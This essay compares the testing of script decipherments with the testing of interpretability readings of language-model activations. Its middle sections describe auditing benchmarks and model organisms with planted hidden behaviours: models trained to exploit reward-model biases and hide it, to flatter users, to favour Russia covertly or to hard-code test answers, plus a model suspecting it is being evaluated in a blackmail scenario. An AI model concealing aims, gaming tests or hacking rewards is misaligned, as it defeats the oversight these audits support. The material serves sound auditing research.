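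In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov argued that when Landa asked for the letters of the alphabet, the scribe wrote Maya signs for syllables that sounded like the letters' Spanish names. The Spanish name for B is "be", so the scribe wrote the sign for the syllable *be*. Knorozov then read the signs in Maya texts as syllables. In one Maya book, two signs stand above a picture of a turkey, and the first is the sign Landa recorded as "cu". The Yucatec Maya word for turkey is *kutz*, so the second sign should be *tzu*, with a silent final vowel. The same sign begins a word above a picture of a dog, followed by one of Landa's signs for L. An old Yucatec word for dog is *tzul*.

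Landa's pairs were genuine, but he was wrong about the unit they matched. Labels for activations can go wrong in the same way. The probes trained on explicit statements about the user had correct labels but did badly on natural conversations.

### The input as a translation

The nearest thing an activation has to the Greek text is the input that the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests on this idea, using inputs for which they could predict what the activation would encode. On the text classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% during training. The researchers suggest that the chosen activation may lack the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. They use the test scores to compare NLAs.

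Researchers can't confirm an inference such as "the user is a doctor" from the input alone, so they need a label that isn't written in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They knew which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description of the model's internal representations at those tokens indicated that the model suspected a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

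That difference between the two groups is real, but the label records where a transcript came from, which may not match what the model believed. A verbalizer might recognise an exam-style question and add "evaluation" from its own knowledge. To guard against this, the researchers had the grader ignore descriptions that only mentioned a test-like format.

One evaluation allows a more direct check, because the researchers could compare the descriptions with the model's own statement. In a scenario that tempts it to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside the statement didn't mention suspicion.

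### Trying the method on solved scripts

A researcher can check a method, rather than a single reading, by running it on a script that others have already deciphered. Davis did this in *Investigations into the Language(s) behind Cretan Hieroglyphic and Linear A* before drawing conclusions about whether two undeciphered scripts of Bronze Age Crete record the same language. His method relies on every language restricting which syllables can follow each other within a word. Signs that look alike in the scripts of this region also tend to have similar sounds, so if two scripts record the same language, their look-alike signs should form many of the same pairs.

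Davis first tested his method on the Cypriot syllabary, treating it as undeciphered. It records Greek, as does Linear B, the script of the Mycenaean palaces, so the method should match Cypriot with Linear B but not with Linear A. He took 60 pairs of neighbouring signs from Cypriot texts and counted how many had a look-alike pair in each of the other scripts. To estimate how many would match by chance, he scrambled the correspondence between the signs a million times and recounted. He counted two scripts as matching only if their score was at least two standard deviations above chance. He then ran the same test on Cretan Hieroglyphic.

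| Script tested | Compared with | Matching pairs out of 60 | Average by chance | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypriot | Linear B | 52 | 47.4 | +2.27 |
| Cypriot | Linear A | 30 | 31.2 | −0.42 |
| Cretan Hieroglyphic | Linear B | 40 | 29.5 | +1.76 |
| Cretan Hieroglyphic | Linear A | 32 | 18.9 | +2.91 |

The method gave the right answer in both control comparisons, then pointed to a shared language behind Cretan Hieroglyphic and Linear A, a result Davis calls a hypothesis. But one control scored 52, the lowest passing score, so with one pair fewer the method would have failed on a case with a known answer. Two comparisons also give little basis for estimating how often the method is wrong. And the control tests only whether two scripts share a language, which is much less than being able to read either of them.

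Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay took the same precaution in 2019 with a neural network that matches words in a lost language to their relatives in a known one. They tried it on Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language of Syria, and on Linear B, where it found the right Greek counterpart for 67.3% of the words that have one. But they told the system which known language to compare each one with. The people who first deciphered Linear B had to discover that it recorded Greek, and nobody knows which language to compare Linear A with.

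Another drawback of testing on solved scripts is that they tend to be the easier ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on those that remain unsolved.

### Models with known contents

AI researchers can build test cases with known answers, the most exact of which are compiled networks. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models), so its users know what each part of an activation represents. However, those weights aren't learned through training, and they are much tidier than a real model's. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small networks trained to follow known designs, is somewhat closer to real models.

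Researchers can't specify every part of a full-sized language model, so they train an existing model further until it has one known property, such as a secret word or a hidden goal. They call the result a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Google model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each question listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. For example, a model deciding whether to buy a car might consider only its colour and horsepower. An auditing agent saw ten questions with the model's answers and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict the model's answers to new questions.

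When a model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking it for the explanation worked at least as well as any tool. When the models gave a false explanation or none, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the answer raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which converts an activation into the words it makes most likely, gave a reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that both tools' outputs mostly reflected which facts the question contained and gave little information about which of them decided the answer. The outputs could therefore correctly describe what an activation encoded without helping to predict what the model would do.

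### Searching for a hidden aim

The task is broader in auditing benchmarks, where the auditor doesn't know what kind of thing to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents about the model. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

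The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading activations. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. The auditor did slightly worse with these tools on the models that had been more effectively trained not to confess.

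These scores measure how useful a reading is as a hint, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. One model had a planted scepticism of AI regulation, and in the easiest version the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The feature labels mentioned only AI governance and criticism of government, but that was enough to make the auditor ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed its scepticism. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. One of its feature labels was closely related to this, describing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

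The NLA success rate of 12% to 15% comes from a game in which an auditor tries to find a hidden aim planted in a single model. Anthropic first ran a version of the game with four teams of human researchers, and three of them found the aim. The model in the NLA experiment had read invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in the scoring.

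In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. The descriptions attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models, and some mentioned the Oxford study, which was not in the NLA's training data. The NLA had correctly identified something specific that the model was hiding.

It's less clear that the information came from the activation, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim and had already learned from the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge the model already had. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden aim. An NLA that started from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would better test whether a reading is true of a particular activation.

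The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never linked them to reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.

### Is planted content easier to read?

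A planted secret may be far easier to find than anything a model picks up in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave good evidence for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran random web text through 33 models with planted training and through the originals, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these differences into words, the words reflected the subject of the planted training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, they included "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with food. An agent with this information identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them.

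The trace probably appears because all the training examples shared one subject, so the model came to represent that subject all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace, though in some models it also weakened the planted facts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. So a tool could do very well on models trained on one subject by detecting a side effect of their training.

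Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method affects how easily a habit can be detected when the behaviour stays the same. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that the habit was about equally strong each time. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average. The researchers then trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. The new models showed the habit just as strongly, but the oracles identified it in only 16.3% of attempts. No method was consistently the easiest to read, and mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make the habit harder to find. A success rate on one set of planted models is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on another set, let alone on a model with no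 planted habit.

Zhong and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a tool that fails even on a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed on a real model, so failures are informative even if successes aren't. This assumes that planted content is never harder to read than natural content, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found reason to doubt that assumption. Narrow training can damage a model. The *Pando* models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and most of it came back when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens also did better on those that had kept more general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest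 that some tools fail on models with planted content because the models are damaged.

The known translation may itself be wrong, as Landa's was. *AuditBench* reports that all its models show their behaviour more strongly than the original model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of these models. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen3-14B. Seven of the 13 passed. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs that would explain their behaviour. For example, a model may have learned to praise Russia's policies without being loyal to Russia. If a decoder then reports no loyalty, the benchmark will count that correct reading as a miss.

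One way to avoid these problems is to study behaviours that arose naturally and establish their causes by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues did this in the study where no activation-reading tool improved predictions about everyday behaviour. They counted a change to the prompt as having an effect if it shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the shift was 15 points or less. The tools still didn't improve the predictions when models from OpenAI and Google made them, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

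This is the strongest evidence that success on models with planted behaviour doesn't carry over to behaviour that wasn't planted. But the two kinds of test differ in more than the origin of the behaviour, because a tool had less to add to the everyday transcripts. The experiments also show only which words in a prompt made a difference. They could show that changing "patient" to "dog" alters the model's advice about potassium, but not whether the model had assumed the user was a doctor.

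## How much material is needed before only one reading fits?

Most activations have no known translation, so researchers can only judge a reading by how well it fits the material they have. Many incompatible readings will fit very little material. Codebreakers have the same problem with short messages. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how long a message has to be before only one solution is left.

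### Unicity distance

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for one other letter throughout the message. The key is the table of these pairings, and there are 26! possible tables (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1). A bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so the size of the key, H(K), is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

A solver who tries a wrong table will usually get gibberish, but a short message can come out as readable English by accident. How often this happens depends on the redundancy of the language, D. If every sequence of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. But most sequences don't make sense in English (a q nearly always has a u after it, for example), and by a common estimate a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits. D is the difference, 3.2 bits per letter, so about one in every 2^(DN)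 sequences of N letters makes sense as English.

Shannon assumed that wrong keys turn the message into random sequences. Since there are 2^H(K) keys to try, the expected number of readable but false solutions is:

2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN)

This number shrinks with every extra letter. It reaches 1 when DN = H(K), and Shannon called that length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

For simple substitution in English, U is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. The chance of a false solution falls sharply around this length. By the same formula, it is at most about one in 800 billion for a 40-letter message.

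The exact figure depends on the estimate of redundancy. Shapiro (2026), in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, uses 3.53 bits a letter and gets 25 letters. Shannon got about 27 from a more detailed calculation, which allowed for short messages not containing every letter. He reported that this agreed with experience, since a 30-letter message nearly always has one solution, while it is usually easy to find several for a 20-letter message. His introduction also gives a rougher figure of 30, which depends on a slip. Shannon measured the key in decimal digits and wrote log₁₀(26!) as 20, but it is about 27, as Diffie (2015) points out in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*.

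A much shorter message can be enough if the key is simple. In an early copy of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, a reader wrote "YB: YRFGRE" in the margin. Moving each letter 12 places along the 24-letter Elizabethan alphabet gives "LO: LESTER", which would be Lord Leicester, a favourite of Elizabeth I. There are only 24 possible shifts. Shapiro allows for 10,000 plausible messages among the 110 billion possible eight-letter sequences, and calculates that the odds of any shift producing one by accident are about 1 in 458,000.

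Shannon offered his formula as a way to test whether a solver had read a message into a text. A solution is trustworthy if it works for material much longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if the material is about that long or shorter.

### Shannon's assumptions

The formula applies when the solver knows what kind of cipher was used, but a solver who is unsure can still use it by counting the choice of cipher as part of the key.

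The solver also has to know the language, which matters much more for lost scripts. Redundancy only helps someone who can recognise a wrong sequence. Shapiro considers a solver who knows how often each group of three letters occurs in English but nothing else. That solver can use only 1.41 bits of redundancy per letter and therefore needs 63 letters instead of 25. Someone who doesn't know the language at all has no value of D to put into the formula. Shannon mentioned messages between Martian invaders as a case where the probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything.

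Some codes never become uniquely readable. If all letters are equally likely and independent of each other, D is zero, and every key remains possible however much text the solver collects.

An activation is more like the Martian message than an English one, because nobody has a table of what a model's internal states normally look like. Without that table, researchers can't calculate a unicity distance for a verbalizer's description. But the principle behind the formula still applies. The material must impose more constraints than the interpreter has free choices, and in some cases researchers can count both.

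### Choices the solver makes along the way

Shannon's key is fixed before the solver reads the first letter. Many false decipherments instead let the solver choose among several values each time a sign occurs. Shannon's paper does not work out this case, but a simple extension of his formula covers it. If the solver gains e bits of freedom at every letter, the expected number of false solutions becomes 2^(H(K) + eN − DN), and the unicity distance becomes:

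U = H(K) / (D − e)

Here is what this gives for a substitution cipher in English, assuming that the alternatives at each sign are equally available and unrelated to each other:

| Alternatives at each sign | Freedom per letter, e (bits) | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 74 |
| 8 | 3 | 442 |
| 10 | 3.3 | no length is enough |

If the solver can choose among ten alternatives at each letter, each letter adds more freedom than the constraints of English remove, so a longer message has more false solutions than a short one. Kircher had the same problem because he could give a sign a new meaning whenever he needed one.

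Shapiro gives an example of a hidden name that is convincing under one search rule but would be worthless under a looser one. A sixteenth-century French dialogue on love appeared under a pseudonym, but the first letters of the fourteen lines of a poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET, and scholars accept him as the author. Even if they had checked both the first and last letters of the lines in five poems, they would have had only ten places to look. If they had allowed any of the first ten letters in each line, they could have chosen the fourteen letters in 10¹⁴ ways, and finding a name would not have been evidence of authorship.

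In the 1950s the American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman examined the many claims that Francis Bacon had hidden messages in Shakespeare's plays. They required a hidden message to be grammatical and make sense, and its key to be unambiguous and usable by anyone, precisely and inflexibly. The web page *A Demonstrably Valid Cipher* applies their rules to the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a romance printed in 1499. The large capitals that open its 38 chapters, taken in order, spell a Latin sentence meaning "Brother Francesco Colonna madly loved Polia", so the solver has no choices to make.

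A correct decipherment can still leave some choices open. In 1952 the English architect Michael Ventris announced that Linear B recorded Greek. Most of its signs stand for a consonant followed by a vowel, which suits Greek badly. His spelling rules often allow the same signs to be read as several Greek words, so *pa-te* can be *patēr* ("father") or *pantes* ("all"). The classicist Douglas Young objected that such loose rules could turn anything into Greek. He told a story about an Oxford scholar who spelled the names of his fellow diners in Ventris's syllables and read them all as Greek gods.

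Palaima (2017), in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, doubts the story because Young gave none of the diners' names, and Young's own name doesn't produce a god's. Palaima compares the trick to the old joke that "ghoti" spells "fish". The letters gh sound like f in "tough", but never at the start of a word. Fixed rules about where each value can occur remove much of the freedom that Young complained of. Ventris could also tolerate some ambiguity in each word because his readings had to fit a large body of text. By 1950 scholars were working with 1,800 inscriptions from Knossos and 636 fuller tablets from Pylos.

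### Scripts with too little text

No one has yet deciphered Linear A, an older script from Crete. Braović et al. (2024) explain in *Deciphering Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* that most of its signs are known because they are related to those of Linear B, but the language is unknown. In Shannon's terms, the key is fairly small, but the redundancy is missing.

In *Archaeological Decipherment* (1974), the American archaeologist and linguist Elizabeth Barber set out a method for estimating how much text a provable decipherment needs, depending on the type of script. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023) reprints her later assessment of that script. She thinks there still isn't enough text if the language of Linear A has no known relatives, or if it works like the Semitic languages. In those languages, consonants and vowels carry separate parts of the meaning, but each Linear A sign combines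 a consonant with a vowel. Even if the language belongs to a known family, she thinks there is barely enough text. With less text than the script requires, according to Barber, nobody can prove or disprove a decipherment. Scholars can still reject one that contradicts itself, but too many others remain.

Barber's clearest example is the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete. It has 241 stamped signs, 45 of them distinct, in a script for which nobody has found another long text. In 1911 George Hempl read it as a Greek text about a prophetess dedicating spoils. Jean Faucounau read it as a hymn to a hero called Arion, in a Greek dialect whose sound changes he had devised to suit the reading. In 2004 five researchers read it as a Luwian document about land ownership, addressed to Nestor. Others have read it as Hittite, Egyptian or a Semitic language. Alice Kober, whose analysis of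 Linear B prepared the way for Ventris's decipherment, observed in 1948 that people had "translated" the disc several times, though very little could be done with it.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the text's shortness is only part of the problem. Ventris guessed in 1940 that the full script had not many more than 60 signs. If it had 60, each standing for a different syllable, there would be 60!/15! ways to assign values to the 45 signs on the disc, and choosing among them would take about 232 bits of information. Suppose the language has 2 bits of redundancy per sign. A solver who knew the language and kept to a fixed table of sign values would then need 116 signs, and the disc has more than twice that. But if the spelling rules left two options at each sign, the solver would need 232 signs, nearly the whole disc. With three options, the solver would need about 560.

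In reality, nobody knows the language, so there is no agreed value for the redundancy, and decipherers make several choices before they assign values to the signs. Ventris read the disc from the rim to the centre, found four times as many prefixes as suffixes, and concluded that its language was unrelated to the others written on Crete. Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, read it from the centre outwards, which would turn those prefixes into suffixes. Evans also took some signs as whole words, while Ventris took them all as syllables. Faucounau adapted the dialect as well, which relaxed the one constraint that could have shown his reading to be wrong.

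### How many examples can a probe fit?

A probe's key is its set of weights. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,097 free parameters, consisting of one weight for each number and a bias that is added to the weighted sum. The probe outputs "doctor" if the total is positive and "not a doctor" if it is negative.

Suppose a researcher has 4,097 labelled activations and wants the total to be exactly +1 for each doctor and −1 for everyone else. This gives 4,097 equations with 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the bias). They have a solution for any set of labels, as long as the activations don't all lie on one flat surface in the space. The researcher could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still find a probe that got every one right. A perfect fit to 4,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the activations represent anything about doctors.

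A linear classifier keeps some of this freedom beyond 4,097 examples. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that with twice as many examples as adjustable numbers, here 8,194, it can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings. Well beyond that point, it can fit almost none of them. A probe that classified 20,000 varied activations perfectly would therefore have found some real pattern, although the pattern might be in the wording of the prompts.

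Real probes usually have less freedom than this. Activations from similar sentences lie close together, so a probe needs very large weights to separate them arbitrarily, and researchers commonly penalise large weights. They also score probes on held-out activations, where memorising the training labels doesn't help.

But researchers make other choices that count towards the key. They may try every layer of the model, several token positions and several wordings of the labels, then report the best result. Choosing one feature from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of a million adds about 20 bits to the key. Suppose, for simplicity, that each feature was active on a random half of the examples. A researcher who searched the whole dictionary for a feature that matched 20 "doctor" and "not a doctor" labels could expect to find about one by luck. Real features are mostly inactive, so the odds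 would differ, but a match on 20 examples would still be much weaker evidence than if the researcher had picked the feature in advance.

Training fixes an activation verbalizer's weights, so a user can't adjust them to get a preferred description, but the user can still choose which layer to read, which tokens to sample and which sentences to quote. Anthropic's test for suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, gave every transcript 50 chances to be flagged, so a flag on its own would have been weak evidence. The result is informative because transcripts of real use had the same 50 chances and were rarely flagged.

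### Charging for the key

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020 that researchers should score a probe by description length, which counts the probe's complexity as well as its mistakes. Description length is the number of bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both already have the 4,000 activations. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit, so the message is 4,000 bits long. The sender could instead train a probe and send its weights, with corrections for any errors, but 4,097 weights can easily take more bits than the labels.

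Voita and Titov also described a version that avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in full, and the sender and receiver both train the same probe on it. They use the probe to predict the next batch, and the sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the predictions. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. Sending a label takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right answer. That is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, and 1 bit if the probe is guessing at 0.5.

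If the first 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from then on, the total is 100 + 3,900 × 0.15, or about 690 bits. If the labels came from coin tosses, the earlier ones don't help to predict the later ones, and the total stays at about 4,000 bits or more. The final probe could fit all 4,000 labels perfectly in both cases, but the total is well below 4,000 bits only in the first. For any encoding method that the two people agree on in advance, at most one in 2^s random labellings can come out at least s bits shorter, so the chance of saving 20 bits by accident is at most about one in a million.

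A short description shows that the labels are easy to recover from the activations, but not that the labels are named correctly or that the model uses the information. The role-played conversations Chen and colleagues used for their probes would probably allow a very short description too, since Garg's classifier could predict the same labels from the words alone.

### Many explanations of one network

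Besides checking whether an activation encodes a property, researchers sometimes look for a mechanistic explanation, which describes the algorithm a network carries out and where in the network each step happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests for such explanations rule out all but one. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate.

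One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR through several different sets of intermediate steps. It might check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is true, and return true if either check passes.

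Méloux and colleagues searched a tiny network for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

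They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carried out its steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both formulas passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different matches to the network.

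As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had only one circuit interpretation.

XOR has only four possible pairs of inputs, so these networks provide very little evidence for ruling out explanations. Adding random noise to the inputs during training reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. A somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had far more varied inputs, but its last few layers alone still contained 3,209 working circuits. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of one size to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations did fall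 with each added function, up to four. They had expected this, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the options to one either, because several were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also see no good reason to reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron than another. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They acknowledge that language models differ greatly from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why it would.

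Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues cite an earlier dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Wu and colleagues answered in part that their explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has inferred about a user, because two explanations can predict the same answers and still differ on what the model inferred.

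When several explanations still fit, how much that matters depends on whether they disagree about the claim being checked. Shannon noted that many keys can decrypt a short message to the same text, because they differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. Similarly, two explanations of the potassium answer might place an inference in different layers but agree that the model treats the user as a doctor. An auditor could accept that conclusion without choosing between the explanations, but would need more evidence to say in which layer the inference happens.

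## Does the reading predict material it was not fitted to?

Two readings that fit the same texts equally well will often disagree about the next text, so new material can show which is wrong. The interpreter has to settle on a reading before seeing the new material, as Champollion did long before Lepsius found the bilingual Canopus Decree. Scholars had no bilingual text to test Ventris's solution to Linear B, but within a year of his announcement they could check it against the drawings on a new tablet.

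### The tripod tablet

On 1 June 1952 Ventris sent a note arguing that the Linear B tablets were in Greek to a small circle of scholars, including Emmett Bennett, who was editing the tablets from Pylos. Chadwick (1958), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, quotes Bennett's letter of 6 July, which objected that Ventris too freely supplied consonants that the script leaves out. In October Bennett expected to keep changing his mind from day to day. He and others also worried about circular reasoning. Ventris had worked out his sign values from the same tablets he then read with them, so he could have shaped the solution to fit those tablets without realising it.

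Carl Blegen, the excavator of Pylos, found the tablet that finally convinced Bennett. It came out of the ground in two pieces, on 4 and 10 June 1952, but nobody could read it until Blegen's team had cleaned it over the winter. In the spring of 1953 Blegen tried Ventris's table of values on the new tablets, and in the middle of May he sent Ventris a copy of this one. He wrote, "All this seems too good to be true. Is coincidence excluded?"

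The order of events is important, but accounts differ. In one, the tablet had convinced Sterling Dow of Harvard by October 1952, which can't be right because the tablet was still illegible then. Tracy (2018), in *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B*, uses private letters to show how much Dow and Blegen did to get the decipherment accepted in North America.

The tablet, PY Ta 641, is an inventory. Each entry has a few words in syllabic signs, a drawing of a vessel and a number. Anyone can see from the drawings that some vessels are cauldrons on three legs and others have four handles, three or none.

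The first entry begins with the signs *ti-ri-po-de* and ends with a drawing of a tripod cauldron and the number 2. No Linear B sign stands for a consonant alone, so scribes spelled "tri" as *ti-ri*. Early Greek had a special ending for two of a thing, and *ti-ri-po-de* spells *tripode*, "two tripods". The next entry records a single cauldron and has only *ti-ri-po*, for *tripos*, because the script leaves out a final s. The sound values therefore gave the right noun in both entries, with the right ending for the number beside it.

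A later entry reads *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we*, followed by a drawing of a pot with four handles and the number 1. *Di-pa* is *depas*, Homer's word for a kind of vessel. The first vowel should be *e*, though Chadwick knew of other words with the same substitution. *Me-wi-jo* means "smaller", and he and Ventris already knew it from tablets that sort children into older and younger. *Qe-to-ro* is "four". The classical Greek form is *tetra-*, but the *q* agrees with Latin *quattuor*. The ending *-owes* comes from the Greek word for "ear", which was also the ordinary word for the handle of a pot. The phrase describes a smaller vessel with four handles. In the final entry, the last word is *a-no-we*, where *an-* means "without", as in "anonymous", and the pot is drawn with no handles.

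| Words on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Drawing | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* … | two tripods | cauldron on three legs | 2 |
| *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | larger vessel, four-eared | four handles | 1 |
| *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | two larger vessels, three-eared | three handles | 2 |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | smaller vessel, four-eared | four handles | 1 |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | smaller vessel, three-eared | three handles | 1 |
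| *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | smaller vessel, earless | no handles | 1 |

Chadwick called the odds against an accidental match astronomical but didn't calculate them. For a rough estimate, suppose Ventris had assigned 80 syllables to 80 signs at random. The chance that the three signs beside the cauldron would come out as *ti*, *ri* and *po* is 1 in 80 × 79 × 78, or about 1 in 490,000. The spelling rules are loose and other Greek words would have suited a cauldron, so suppose 100 different results would count as a match. The chance is then about 1 in 5,000. For the four signs of *qe-to-ro-we*, with 1,000 acceptable results, it is about 1 in 32,000. The chance of both matches is about 1 in 160 million.

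That figure overstates the case for Ventris, because he had picked his values for their ability to make Greek words, and such values are more likely than random ones to make further Greek words. But he could not have picked them to fit drawings he had never seen. Matching the words to the pots' handles would be weak evidence by itself, because if a critic had already accepted that the three words meant "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless", chance would match them to the right pots one time in six. The test is strong because Ventris's values produced those three words at all.

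Some of the tablet did not fit the reading. In the second row of the table, *me-zo-e* has the ending for two vessels, but the entry records one. Chadwick attributed this to a scribe who was already thinking of the next entry, where the ending is correct. No known Greek word quite matches *qe-to*, the name given to three narrow-necked jars, and the phrases that describe the tripods have too many possible translations. Interpreters can abuse appeals to scribal error. Here the appeal explains one ending on a tablet where nearly everything else agrees, and scribes demonstrably made such slips in formulas they repeated many times.

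### Beattie's objections

Arthur Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh, had taught Chadwick and was the most persistent critic of the decipherment. He attributed the agreement between words and drawings to chance, helped by the many ways of pronouncing each sign. In a footnote to *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (Beattie, 1956), he discussed another of Ventris's examples, an eight-sign word that reads as "son of Eteocles". Ventris had argued that coincidence was a poor explanation because eight signs allow 200 billion combinations. Beattie replied that "given 200 billion variations, anything may happen". To judge either argument, we need to know how many of those combinations Ventris would have accepted as a success. A match by luck is very unlikely if he would have accepted only a few thousand Greek names, but unsurprising if almost any string could pass as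 a name.

Beattie was right that a fair test has to count the misses. He found that a third of the names in a list of condiment plants needed irregular spellings, and thought this enough to discredit the rest. In 1964 the American classicist Saul Levin tried to verify the signs one at a time by a very strict standard. According to Chadwick, about half passed, and the others failed only because there was too little evidence of the kind Levin required.

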